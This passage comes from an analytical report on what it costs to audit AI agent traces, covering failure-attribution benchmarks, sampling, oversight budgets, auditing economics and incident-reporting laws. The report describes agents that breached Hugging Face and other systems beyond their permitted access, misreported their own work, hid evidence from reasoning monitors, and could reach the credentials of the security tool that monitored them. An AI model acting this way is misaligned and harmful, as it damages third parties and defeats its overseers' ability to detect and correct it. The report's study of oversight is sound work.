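A method can score well without identifying what caused the failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. It scored this high because, when no single action had ruined a run, the label marked the point where the agent gave up. In one set of 596 failures, only 11.1% had a decisive step that could be confirmed by replaying the run.

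Such rules do poorly on Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 16% of the automatically generated cases, so the best recent methods on those cases must be using the content of the logs. But Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 cases and found that many of the labels are debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a set of 289 cases that experts could explain in more than one way.

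The logs in Who&When are also short compared with the work agents now do. *Traverse* contains 1,423 runs of up to 200 steps, and people marked the first mistake in each failed run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find that mistake. The highest accuracy was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

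Failures are hard to trace partly because the last step looked correct in 84% of failed runs. After a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% after a correct one, so many of the errors a reader finds are only consequences of the first. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. It found the first mistake more accurately than the leading models. A small model like this makes each audit cheap once somebody has paid for the labels. But Scout was trained on at most 128,000 tokens at a time, so a trace of 5 million tokens would have to be cut into about 40 pieces.

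Better recording can make an investigation more accurate as well as quicker. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests attribution on traces that include both what each agent read and what it wrote. Using these full traces improved results by up to 76.5%, according to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026).

### Finding every error in a trace

An auditor may want a list of everything that went wrong. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could produce one, using 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the type of 18% of the errors in web research and 5% in software repair, or about 11% overall. Some traces were too long for the models to read.

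An AI investigator's flags are much more accurate when it judges the trace in pieces. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge each model call and tool call separately, with additional checks for patterns across the whole run, such as repeated calls. In web research, 82% of the places it flagged contained a marked error, compared with 29% when the same model read the whole trace at once. In software repair traces, which are longer, the figures were 86% and 7%. The researchers work for Deepchecks, the company that developed the method.

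Madvil and colleagues' method got both the place and the type right for 62% of the errors it reported in web research and 64% in software repair. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, instead measured the share of real errors that their system, Sauron, found, which was 44% and 10% respectively. An organisation can use the first measure to estimate how much time its staff will waste on false findings, and the second to estimate how much the audit will miss. Both groups also scored how well their systems identified the types of error in each trace, and their results on that measure were almost equal.

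These tests allow a rough comparison with human labour. The people who marked the TRAIL traces took 30 to 40 minutes for each and earned $12.66. At $60 an hour, that time would cost about $35. Sauron cost about $5.70 per trace with GPT-5.6 Sol, or $1.40 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Sauron was much cheaper, but it missed more than half of the errors that people had marked.

### Specific questions and quoted evidence

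Models do much better when someone tells them exactly what to check. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent. People had already judged whether each run met a list of requirements, 2,586 in all. One requirement was that the spending total in a saved report matched the account data the agent had retrieved.

Sauron first groups requirements that probably depend on the same evidence. A model then searches the trace and the agent's final files with short queries and proposes claims, citing the location of the evidence for each. A program checks exact claims, such as figures, against the source. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation. It receives only the claim and the quoted passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

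With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of those it reported as unmet really were. The whole test cost $298, or about $3 per run. Sauron's verdicts differed from people's on 65 requirements, in all but three cases over the meaning of the requirement rather than the evidence.

In a smaller test of Sauron's parts, verifying the claims accounted for about 40% of the cost. Removing this step lowered the accuracy score from 0.96 to 0.93. Giving the model the whole trace instead of letting it search tripled the cost and raised the score by only 0.01.

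These runs were short, with a median of 53 recorded events. The test also supplied the requirements, whereas an incident investigator often has to work out what to ask. But once an investigation produces a specific claim, such as that an agent used a certain password before anyone approved it, the results suggest that a model can check it cheaply and well.

### The labour of checking

The amount of human checking an audit needs depends on how many findings there are and how hard each is to verify. Suppose the 39,000-word summary contains one factual claim every 50 words, or 780 claims. If each takes ten minutes to verify, checking them all takes 130 hours, about fifty times as long as reading the summary. A summary of the same length that covered 65 billion tokens instead of 6.5 billion would take just as long to check.

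Some claims take much longer to check than others. A program can confirm a quotation almost instantly. Finding out who sent a message may take a few minutes, while checking a claim about an agent's motive may take hours of reading and reruns.

A detector that needs very little computing time can still create a lot of work for reviewers. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares an agent's internal state with its state in successful runs. It takes about a thousandth of a second per run. When 1% of runs were failures and the detector was set to flag 10% of successful runs, only 6% of its alerts were actual failures. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 1,050 alerts, including about 60 failures, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take 175 hours. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

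### How many findings to check

An organisation can check a random sample if it only needs to know how reliable the findings are overall. The table shows how many findings it must check to be 95% confident that the share of wrong ones is below a given limit.

| Wrong findings in the sample | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| One | 46 | 93 | 473 |
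| Two | 61 | 124 | 628 |

If 59 randomly chosen findings are all correct, probably fewer than 5% of all the findings are wrong. At ten minutes each, checking the sample takes about 10 hours, compared with 130 hours for all 780. The organisation should choose the sample size in advance, because sampling until the result looks good makes the findings seem more reliable than they are.

As with sampling runs, the cost hardly depends on the total number of findings. But up to 39 of the 780 could still be wrong, and nobody would know which. If a finding could lead a company to accuse someone or notify a customer, a person has to check it individually.

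A sample can also hide differences between kinds of finding. If the findings fall into 20 groups and the organisation wants to confirm that the error rate is below 10% in each one, it needs 29 checks per group. That makes 580 checks, or 97 hours, even if every finding is correct.

To measure what the model left out, a person has to read random stretches of the original traces, mark the important events and check whether the summary includes them, because checking the findings doesn't reveal omissions. Reading one 50,000-token stretch takes two and a half hours. If each stretch contains four important events, finding 200 of them takes 125 hours. If the summary includes 146 of those 200, it probably includes between 67% and 79% of all the important events. Measuring omissions can therefore take about as much labour as checking every claim in the summary.

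### When the auditor makes the agent's mistakes

Like using a larger sample, having a model reread the traces helps only if its misses are random. The table shows results for a model that misses 20% of harmful actions on the first reading, in one case with all misses random and in the other with half due to a blind spot.

| Readings | Missed if all misses are random | Missed if half come from a blind spot |
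|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

In one *TRAJDEBUG* experiment, the researchers asked a single model 40 times which step had caused each failure and took the most common answer. That answer was right in only 29.6% of cases, and asking more often would not have corrected the other 70%.

The problem may be worse if the auditor is the same model as the agent. If the model misinterpreted an instruction as the agent, it may do so again as the auditor and mark the action as correct. Sanayei and colleagues cite research showing that models can favour text they wrote. This may have affected the July investigation, where one model was both agent and analyst.

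A different model can catch some of these errors. In Sauron's main test, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the work of Claude Opus 4.8, so the results don't show how well a model would audit itself. But different models can share weaknesses, especially if they learned from similar data. Rahman and colleagues found that some models tended to flag correct runs and others to miss real failures. An organisation could use one model of each kind and have a person review the runs on which they disagree. This roughly doubles the reading cost, and it won't help when both models make the same mistake.

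Exact searches don't depend on a model's judgment. If investigators know a stolen password or a server's address, a program can find every occurrence in the traces. Exact searches can't find harmful behaviour that has no fixed wording. In Rahman and colleagues' safety review, a search for suspicious patterns missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions they identified.

Requiring a quotation for every finding prevents an auditor from inventing evidence, because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the trace. But the auditor can still choose a misleading passage or misinterpret a genuine one. The quotation may also come from an agent's false account of its own work. Sanayei and colleagues tested cases in which an agent's claims contradicted the files it left behind. Two other AI checkers given the full trace flagged the honest versions of these runs more often than the false ones. Sauron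 usually told the two apart because it compared the trace with the files.

### Will better models close the gap?

There is good evidence that AI investigators are improving. On the automatically generated part of Who&When, when models were given the whole log at once, GPT-4o found the step that caused the failure in 13.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 found it in 46.4%. Cheaper models can also do well. On TRAIL, Sauron located about as many errors with GPT-5.6 Terra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, at a quarter of the cost.

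A better model may not be enough by itself, though. *FALAT* (2026) found that larger models alone did not reliably find the right step, and that a structured search improved their results. An auditor that does well on existing agents may do worse on newer ones, which can work for longer. Several of the studies above found that accuracy drops as traces grow. Sanayei and colleagues also cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide the evidence it was meant to detect.

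Lower token prices don't guarantee cheaper audits either, because they also make it cheaper to run more agents. Suppose the price falls by 90% and an organisation responds by having its agents do ten times as much work, with ten times as many actions. If the auditor flags the same share of those actions and a person spends an hour on each finding at $60, the cost of human review rises tenfold.

| | Before | After |
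|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reading the traces with AI | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Findings for people to check | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human checking | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Audit cost as a share of run cost | 26% | 80% |

To bring the share back to 26%, the auditor would have to send people a tenth as many findings for the same amount of activity. If 90% of the original findings were false alarms, a perfect auditor could do this by eliminating them, but only once, because every remaining finding would be real. If the agents' output then grew tenfold again, so would human checking, unless the agents misbehaved less often or people could safely check many similar findings together.

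## How much should be set aside for oversight, and who pays?

An organisation has to plan its spending on oversight before it knows what its agents will do wrong. It pays for recording and screening (routine automated checks of traces) whether or not anything goes wrong. It also has to set aside money for investigations without knowing how many there will be or how large.

### A budget for $100 million of agents

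Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing for its agents. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI tokens a day, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, so $100 million would pay for about 640 researchers' tokens for a year.

| Part of the budget | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1% of agent computing | $1 million |
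| Screening | 3% of agent computing | $3 million |
| Expected investigations | Four, at $1 million each | $4 million |
| **Total before the reserve** | | **$8 million** |
| Reserve for a large investigation | One every ten years, at $20 million | $2 million |
| **Total** | | **$10 million** |

The recording budget is generous for text, which costs almost nothing to store, but it also has to cover copies of the machines the agents work on. The screening budget is enough for a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 to read every trace once, at a little under 2% of the run cost. That leaves about $1.3 million for people to check what the model flags, or roughly 12 full-time employees at $60 an hour. The outside investigation of the July attack used about $400,000 in credits, so the company could pay for a similar one with $1 million and have money left for labour and reruns.

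The $20 million for a large investigation is less than half of what OpenAI's search of its logs had probably cost by early December. Saving $2 million a year would give the company $10 million after five years, but there is a 41% chance of a large incident in that time. The company therefore needs insurance or a line of credit as well as savings.

Screening may cost far more than $3 million. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers (the compute used to run a model rather than train it). At that rate, screening all the company's agents would cost $20 million, and the whole budget would be $27 million.

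Monitoring may take up less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing, because as of August it covered training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by a newer model, Astra. The company has not disclosed what share of its total computing this monitored work makes up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The cost of monitoring also varies a lot between kinds of work.

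Much of that variation may come from how often cheap checks trigger expensive ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring that starts with probes of a model's internal activity. Suspicious cases can then go to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a longer automated investigation and finally a person. Suppose checking a run costs 1% of the run's own cost with probes, 25% with the reviewing model and 200% with the investigating agent. If the reviewing model sees 10% of all activity and the agent sees 1%, screening costs 5.5% of the run cost. If less precise probes send half of all activity to the reviewing model, screening costs 15.5%.

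### When the agents do twice as much

Suppose the company's agents now do twice as much work, for $200 million a year. The number of incidents doubles, and each involves twice as much data.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent computing | $100 million | $200 million |
| Recording | $1 million | $2 million |
| Screening | $3 million | $6 million |
| Investigations | 4 × $1 million = $4 million | 8 × $2 million = $16 million |
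| **Total before the reserve** | **$8 million** | **$24 million** |
| Investigations as a share of agent computing | 4% | 8% |
| Total as a share of agent computing | 8% | 12% |

The cost of investigations quadruples even though each one's cost grows only in proportion to its data. The reserve also quadruples, from $2 million a year to $8 million, if large incidents happen every five years instead of every ten and cost $40 million instead of $20 million. The whole budget then rises from 10% of spending on agent computing to 16%.

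This result depends on both assumptions about incidents.

| What doubles along with activity | Investigations | Cost | Share of agent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of incidents | 8 at $2 million | $16 million | 8% |
| Only the number | 8 at $1 million | $8 million | 4% |
| Only the size | 4 at $2 million | $8 million | 4% |
| Neither | 4 at $1 million | $4 million | 2% |

As with the shop's refund agent, twice as many tasks of the same kind should double the number of incidents but not the cost of auditing each one. Tasks that are twice as long are likely to double both. Larger groups of agents could have the same effect if the agents can communicate, since one agent's discovery can draw in more of the others.

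The amount to set aside also depends on the cost per investigation. If half of the $1 million is a fixed cost, such as getting access to systems, doubling the data raises the cost of each investigation only to $1.5 million. The eight investigations then cost $12 million, or 6% of spending on agent computing.

Under the original assumptions, investigations would take 16% of agent computing after two doublings and 64% after four. After five, they would cost more than the agents. That could happen quickly. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by the company's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Growth can't last long at that rate, but five doublings would take only about five months.

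A company can avoid this by making incidents rarer. If the chance of an incident per unit of activity halved each time activity doubled, the share would stay at 4%. Some reductions may be cheap. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate of such attacks in the test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left out such safeguards to measure what its models could do at their most capable, so using them everywhere would defeat the purpose of some tests.

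### What economists have worked out about auditing

Economists studied how much to spend on checking long before AI agents existed. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for an audit. If each report the borrower makes either always or never triggers an audit, the best contract is an ordinary debt. For example, the borrower owes $100, and the investor audits only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay in full. If the investor also accepted $60 without an audit, the borrower would always pay $60.

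Applying Townsend's result to agents would mean auditing only the runs that report a problem. The rule works for the loan because the borrower knows the truth, an audit reveals it with certainty, and paying the full $100 is enough proof that no audit is needed. An agent's report that it has finished a task is much weaker proof. The refund agent that paid $480 instead of $48 would have reported success, so the shop would never have audited that run.

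Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) that random audits can deter cheating as well as auditing everyone, at a lower cost. Suppose someone can gain $100 by cheating, but loses the $100 and pays a $900 fine if an audit catches them. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of an audit exceeds 10%, so auditing just over one case in ten is enough. Mookherjee and Png also found that the best scheme rewards people when an audit shows they were honest.

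Random audits should deter the companies that build or run agents more than the agents themselves, because companies pay fines and have staff who want to avoid them. An agent's run is usually over by the time anyone audits it. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but models trained that way have sometimes learned to hide it. Random checks of agents are still useful for measuring how often they misbehave, even if the checks deter nothing.

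In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend on preventing a breach. Suppose a company expects to lose $10 million a year to incidents if it does nothing. Spending $2.5 million on protection halves the expected loss, and spending $7.5 million cuts it to a quarter:

expected loss = $10 million / (1 + spending / $2.5 million)

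| Spending on protection | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $7.1 million | $8.1 million |
| **$2.5 million** | **$5 million** | **$7.5 million** |
| $5 million | $3.3 million | $8.3 million |
| $7.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The company does best by spending $2.5 million and accepting half of the loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of such formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. By that rule, spending $20 million a year on screening makes sense only if incidents would otherwise cost more than $54 million a year.

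Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible formulas can justify spending above the 37% limit. Applying the limit also requires an estimate of the expected loss, which nobody can make with confidence for agents whose abilities change every few months.

The more serious problem is that a company may count only its own losses. Suppose incidents would cost the company $10 million a year and other organisations another $30 million. By the formula above, the best amount for the company to spend on protection would be $2.5 million if it counted only its own losses, and $7.5 million if it had to bear the full $40 million. In July, a budget based only on OpenAI's own losses would have left out the damage to Hugging Face.

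### Catching an incident earlier

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11. If OpenAI dates the breach from that moment, the alert would have come before agents shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials with one another on the morning of July 10.

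Stopping the agents then would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and most of the investigation that followed. But it might not have protected everyone, because on July 9 agents were already running commands on a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and storing files in an account they had no right to use.

Early detection also leaves less to investigate. If one more agent joins an attack every hour, the agents run for a total of 7,260 hours in five days. Stopping them after two and a half days reduces the total to 1,830 hours. Halving the time to detection can therefore cut the cost of reading the traces by about three-quarters.

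Somebody still has to act on the alert. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these warnings came weeks before the attack. Another alert on July 5 led the company to take the package server offline, but testing resumed on July 7.

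OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags suspicious activity. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

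The claim about the July attack also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then adjusted its monitors to that incident. Agents may also attack the monitoring systems. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display agents' activity as carefully as any other critical security system.

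Testing those systems adds a little to the cost of screening. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research each spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. At $300 an hour, their combined six weeks of work would cost about $72,000.

For the company with $100 million of agents, screening at OpenAI's rate costs $17 million a year more than the cheap version. If the more expensive screening halved the cost of investigations and the reserve, it would save $3 million a year. To pay for itself, it would also have to prevent at least $14 million a year in other losses, such as damage to other organisations and interruptions to the company's own work. If all the company's agents had to stop for two weeks, about $3.8 million of computing would go unused.

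Better screening can also raise the cost of investigations at first, because it finds incidents that nobody would have noticed. The company might go from four known incidents a year to eight without its agents behaving any worse. That is a reason to set aside more money for investigations in the year the company introduces new monitoring.

### Limiting activity to what can be audited

A company could instead limit its agents' activity to what it can afford to audit. If investigations cost $4 million for $100 million of activity and quadruple each time activity doubles, a company willing to spend $9 million on investigations could allow up to $150 million of activity. Doubling that activity to $300 million would raise the cost of investigations to $36 million.

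A limit on all agent runs would mostly prevent harmless ones. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, a company that halves its activity loses about 999 useful runs for every bad one it avoids. Someone might also die waiting for a result, or a less scrupulous competitor might do the work instead. A limit makes more sense for the minority of runs in which an incident is likely or would do serious damage.

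Some evidence suggests that the risk is concentrated in this way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

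OpenAI learned this only afterward, but a company can know in advance whether an agent can run code, reach the internet or use someone's credentials. OpenAI chose its restrictions partly based on that access. Immediately after the July attack, it paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided, one kind of work at a time, what could resume. It also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

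On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and moved it to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Because OpenAI could put much of the computing to other uses, a limit on the riskiest work can cost much less than the activity it stops. But the limit reduces total risk only if the replacement work is safer or easier to audit.

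### Who paid in 2026

Hugging Face paid for its own response to the July attack, including outside forensic specialists and a partial rebuild of its infrastructure. Its only contribution to these costs was having flaws that the agents could exploit.

OpenAI paid for its own response too, including outside lawyers and security specialists. In the first hours of July 20, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Staff then rebuilt the compromised systems. OpenAI is also paying for its expanded monitoring, and a spokesperson said it would not pass that cost on to customers. JFrog, which makes the package server, had to fix the flaws that the agents found.

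The outside investigators used credits that OpenAI donated, but METR paid its own staff, so METR's donors paid for some of the work of explaining what OpenAI's agents had done. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. A tenth of that would pay for seven investigations at $1 million each.

If developers had to pay for their victims' investigations, they would have a reason to spend more on prevention. But the victim has to know which developer to bill, and Hugging Face didn't know until a week after the attack ended. A smaller victim without good logs might never have found out. A fund that all large developers pay into could cover such cases, though each developer would then have less reason to prevent its own incidents.

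### Records and access for investigators

Even an investigator with enough money needs evidence. METR published a proposal on July 28, the day before its staff arrived at OpenAI. As The Decoder reports, METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour
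- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI models for similar behaviour.

Where possible, they would also retrain models without parts of the training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

METR's focus on the worst incidents makes sense given its own figures. In May, it documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them at $1 million each would cost $44 million, not including any retraining. METR also suggests shorter initial investigations, which could give the public the basic facts sooner.

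Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report contain what a company can share without much risk, such as the exact version of the model, a description of the agent's tools and logs with personal details removed. The company would keep the rest of the evidence for investigators to request, including the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

For serious incidents, they propose giving the investigator secure access to the model itself, either at the company's offices or through a special connection. The investigator would need the same version and settings as in the incident. This was the main thing missing from the July investigation.

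Some customers don't want their data kept. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the provider normally stores nothing. If an agent causes harm under such an agreement, investigators may have no record of what it did. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions for these agreements, which would at least make some incidents, such as deliberate misuse, less likely.

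Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Evaluators who already know a company's systems would lose less time at the start of an investigation. Somebody would have to pay them even in years without incidents, so this replaces an unpredictable cost with a fixed one. Working inside the company could also make them less independent, especially if the company pays them. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is taking steps to become such an evaluator.

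### Deadlines and records required by law

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents.

| Law | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 days after a death, or 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
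| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as the cost of one investigation in the budget above. Illinois goes beyond reporting by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

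How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law covers cases such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, so it is unclear whether California would have required a report. Companies should therefore budget for incidents that are expensive to investigate but that they aren't legally required to report.

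The EU's AI Act has the clearest rule on log retention. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would have covered the three months OpenAI took to find the New South Wales case. But many agents, including most coding agents, probably don't count as high-risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The start date has also been uncertain, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

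California's law has no comparable rule for agents' traces, so a company there could report an incident on time and still have deleted the evidence needed to explain it.

The EU allows companies to submit an incomplete first report and add to it later. The voluntary code for general-purpose models gives them until 60 days after resolving the incident to file the final report. An earlier draft, as Ezell and colleagues note, called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis. The EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis.

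The July attack shows how little a company may know when a deadline arrives. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on July 20, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 and a 15-day deadline on August 4. By August 4, the outside investigators still had only the first, incomplete set of traces to work from and had not measured how much was missing. The main reports came out about three weeks later.

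### Staff and computing on standby

A deadline makes an investigation more expensive because the company has to do the same work in less time. Suppose it takes 300 hours of labour to establish enough facts for a first report. Four people working eight hours a day can do it in 15 days, or about 11 working days. A 72-hour deadline requires nine people working 12 hours a day, and a two-day deadline requires 13 people working those hours.

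Four incidents a year take only 1,200 hours of this work, or $72,000 at $60 an hour. Employing nine people full-time to wait for incidents would cost about $970,000. Most companies will train people who have other jobs and call them in when necessary. That is much cheaper, but the company still has to pay for training and practice, and these employees' usual work stops during an incident.

Incidents can also overlap. If four incidents a year occur at random times, one will begin within 72 hours of another about once every eight years. With eight a year, this will happen about once every two years. Real incidents probably overlap more often, because one flaw can affect many agents and one search can uncover several cases.

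Someone must also be available to respond to alerts around the clock. Keeping one person at a desk at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $526,000 at $60 an hour. Doing this for three teams, such as safety, security and research, would cost about $1.6 million, more than half of the $3 million screening budget. Letting staff respond from home costs less, though they may take longer to start.

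The company also needs computing capacity at short notice. To repeat the July investigators' twelve sweeps in one day, it would need to read about 54 million tokens a minute, more than their first rate limit allowed. With twice as much data, it would need to read about 108 million tokens a minute.

A company that rents its models can agree on a higher limit with the provider in advance. One with its own chips can use them between incidents for work it can interrupt, such as training or routine tests. Both should also arrange in advance for the safety filters to let investigators read real attack commands, because if a filter blocks the traces, investigators could lose much of the time before a 72-hour deadline.
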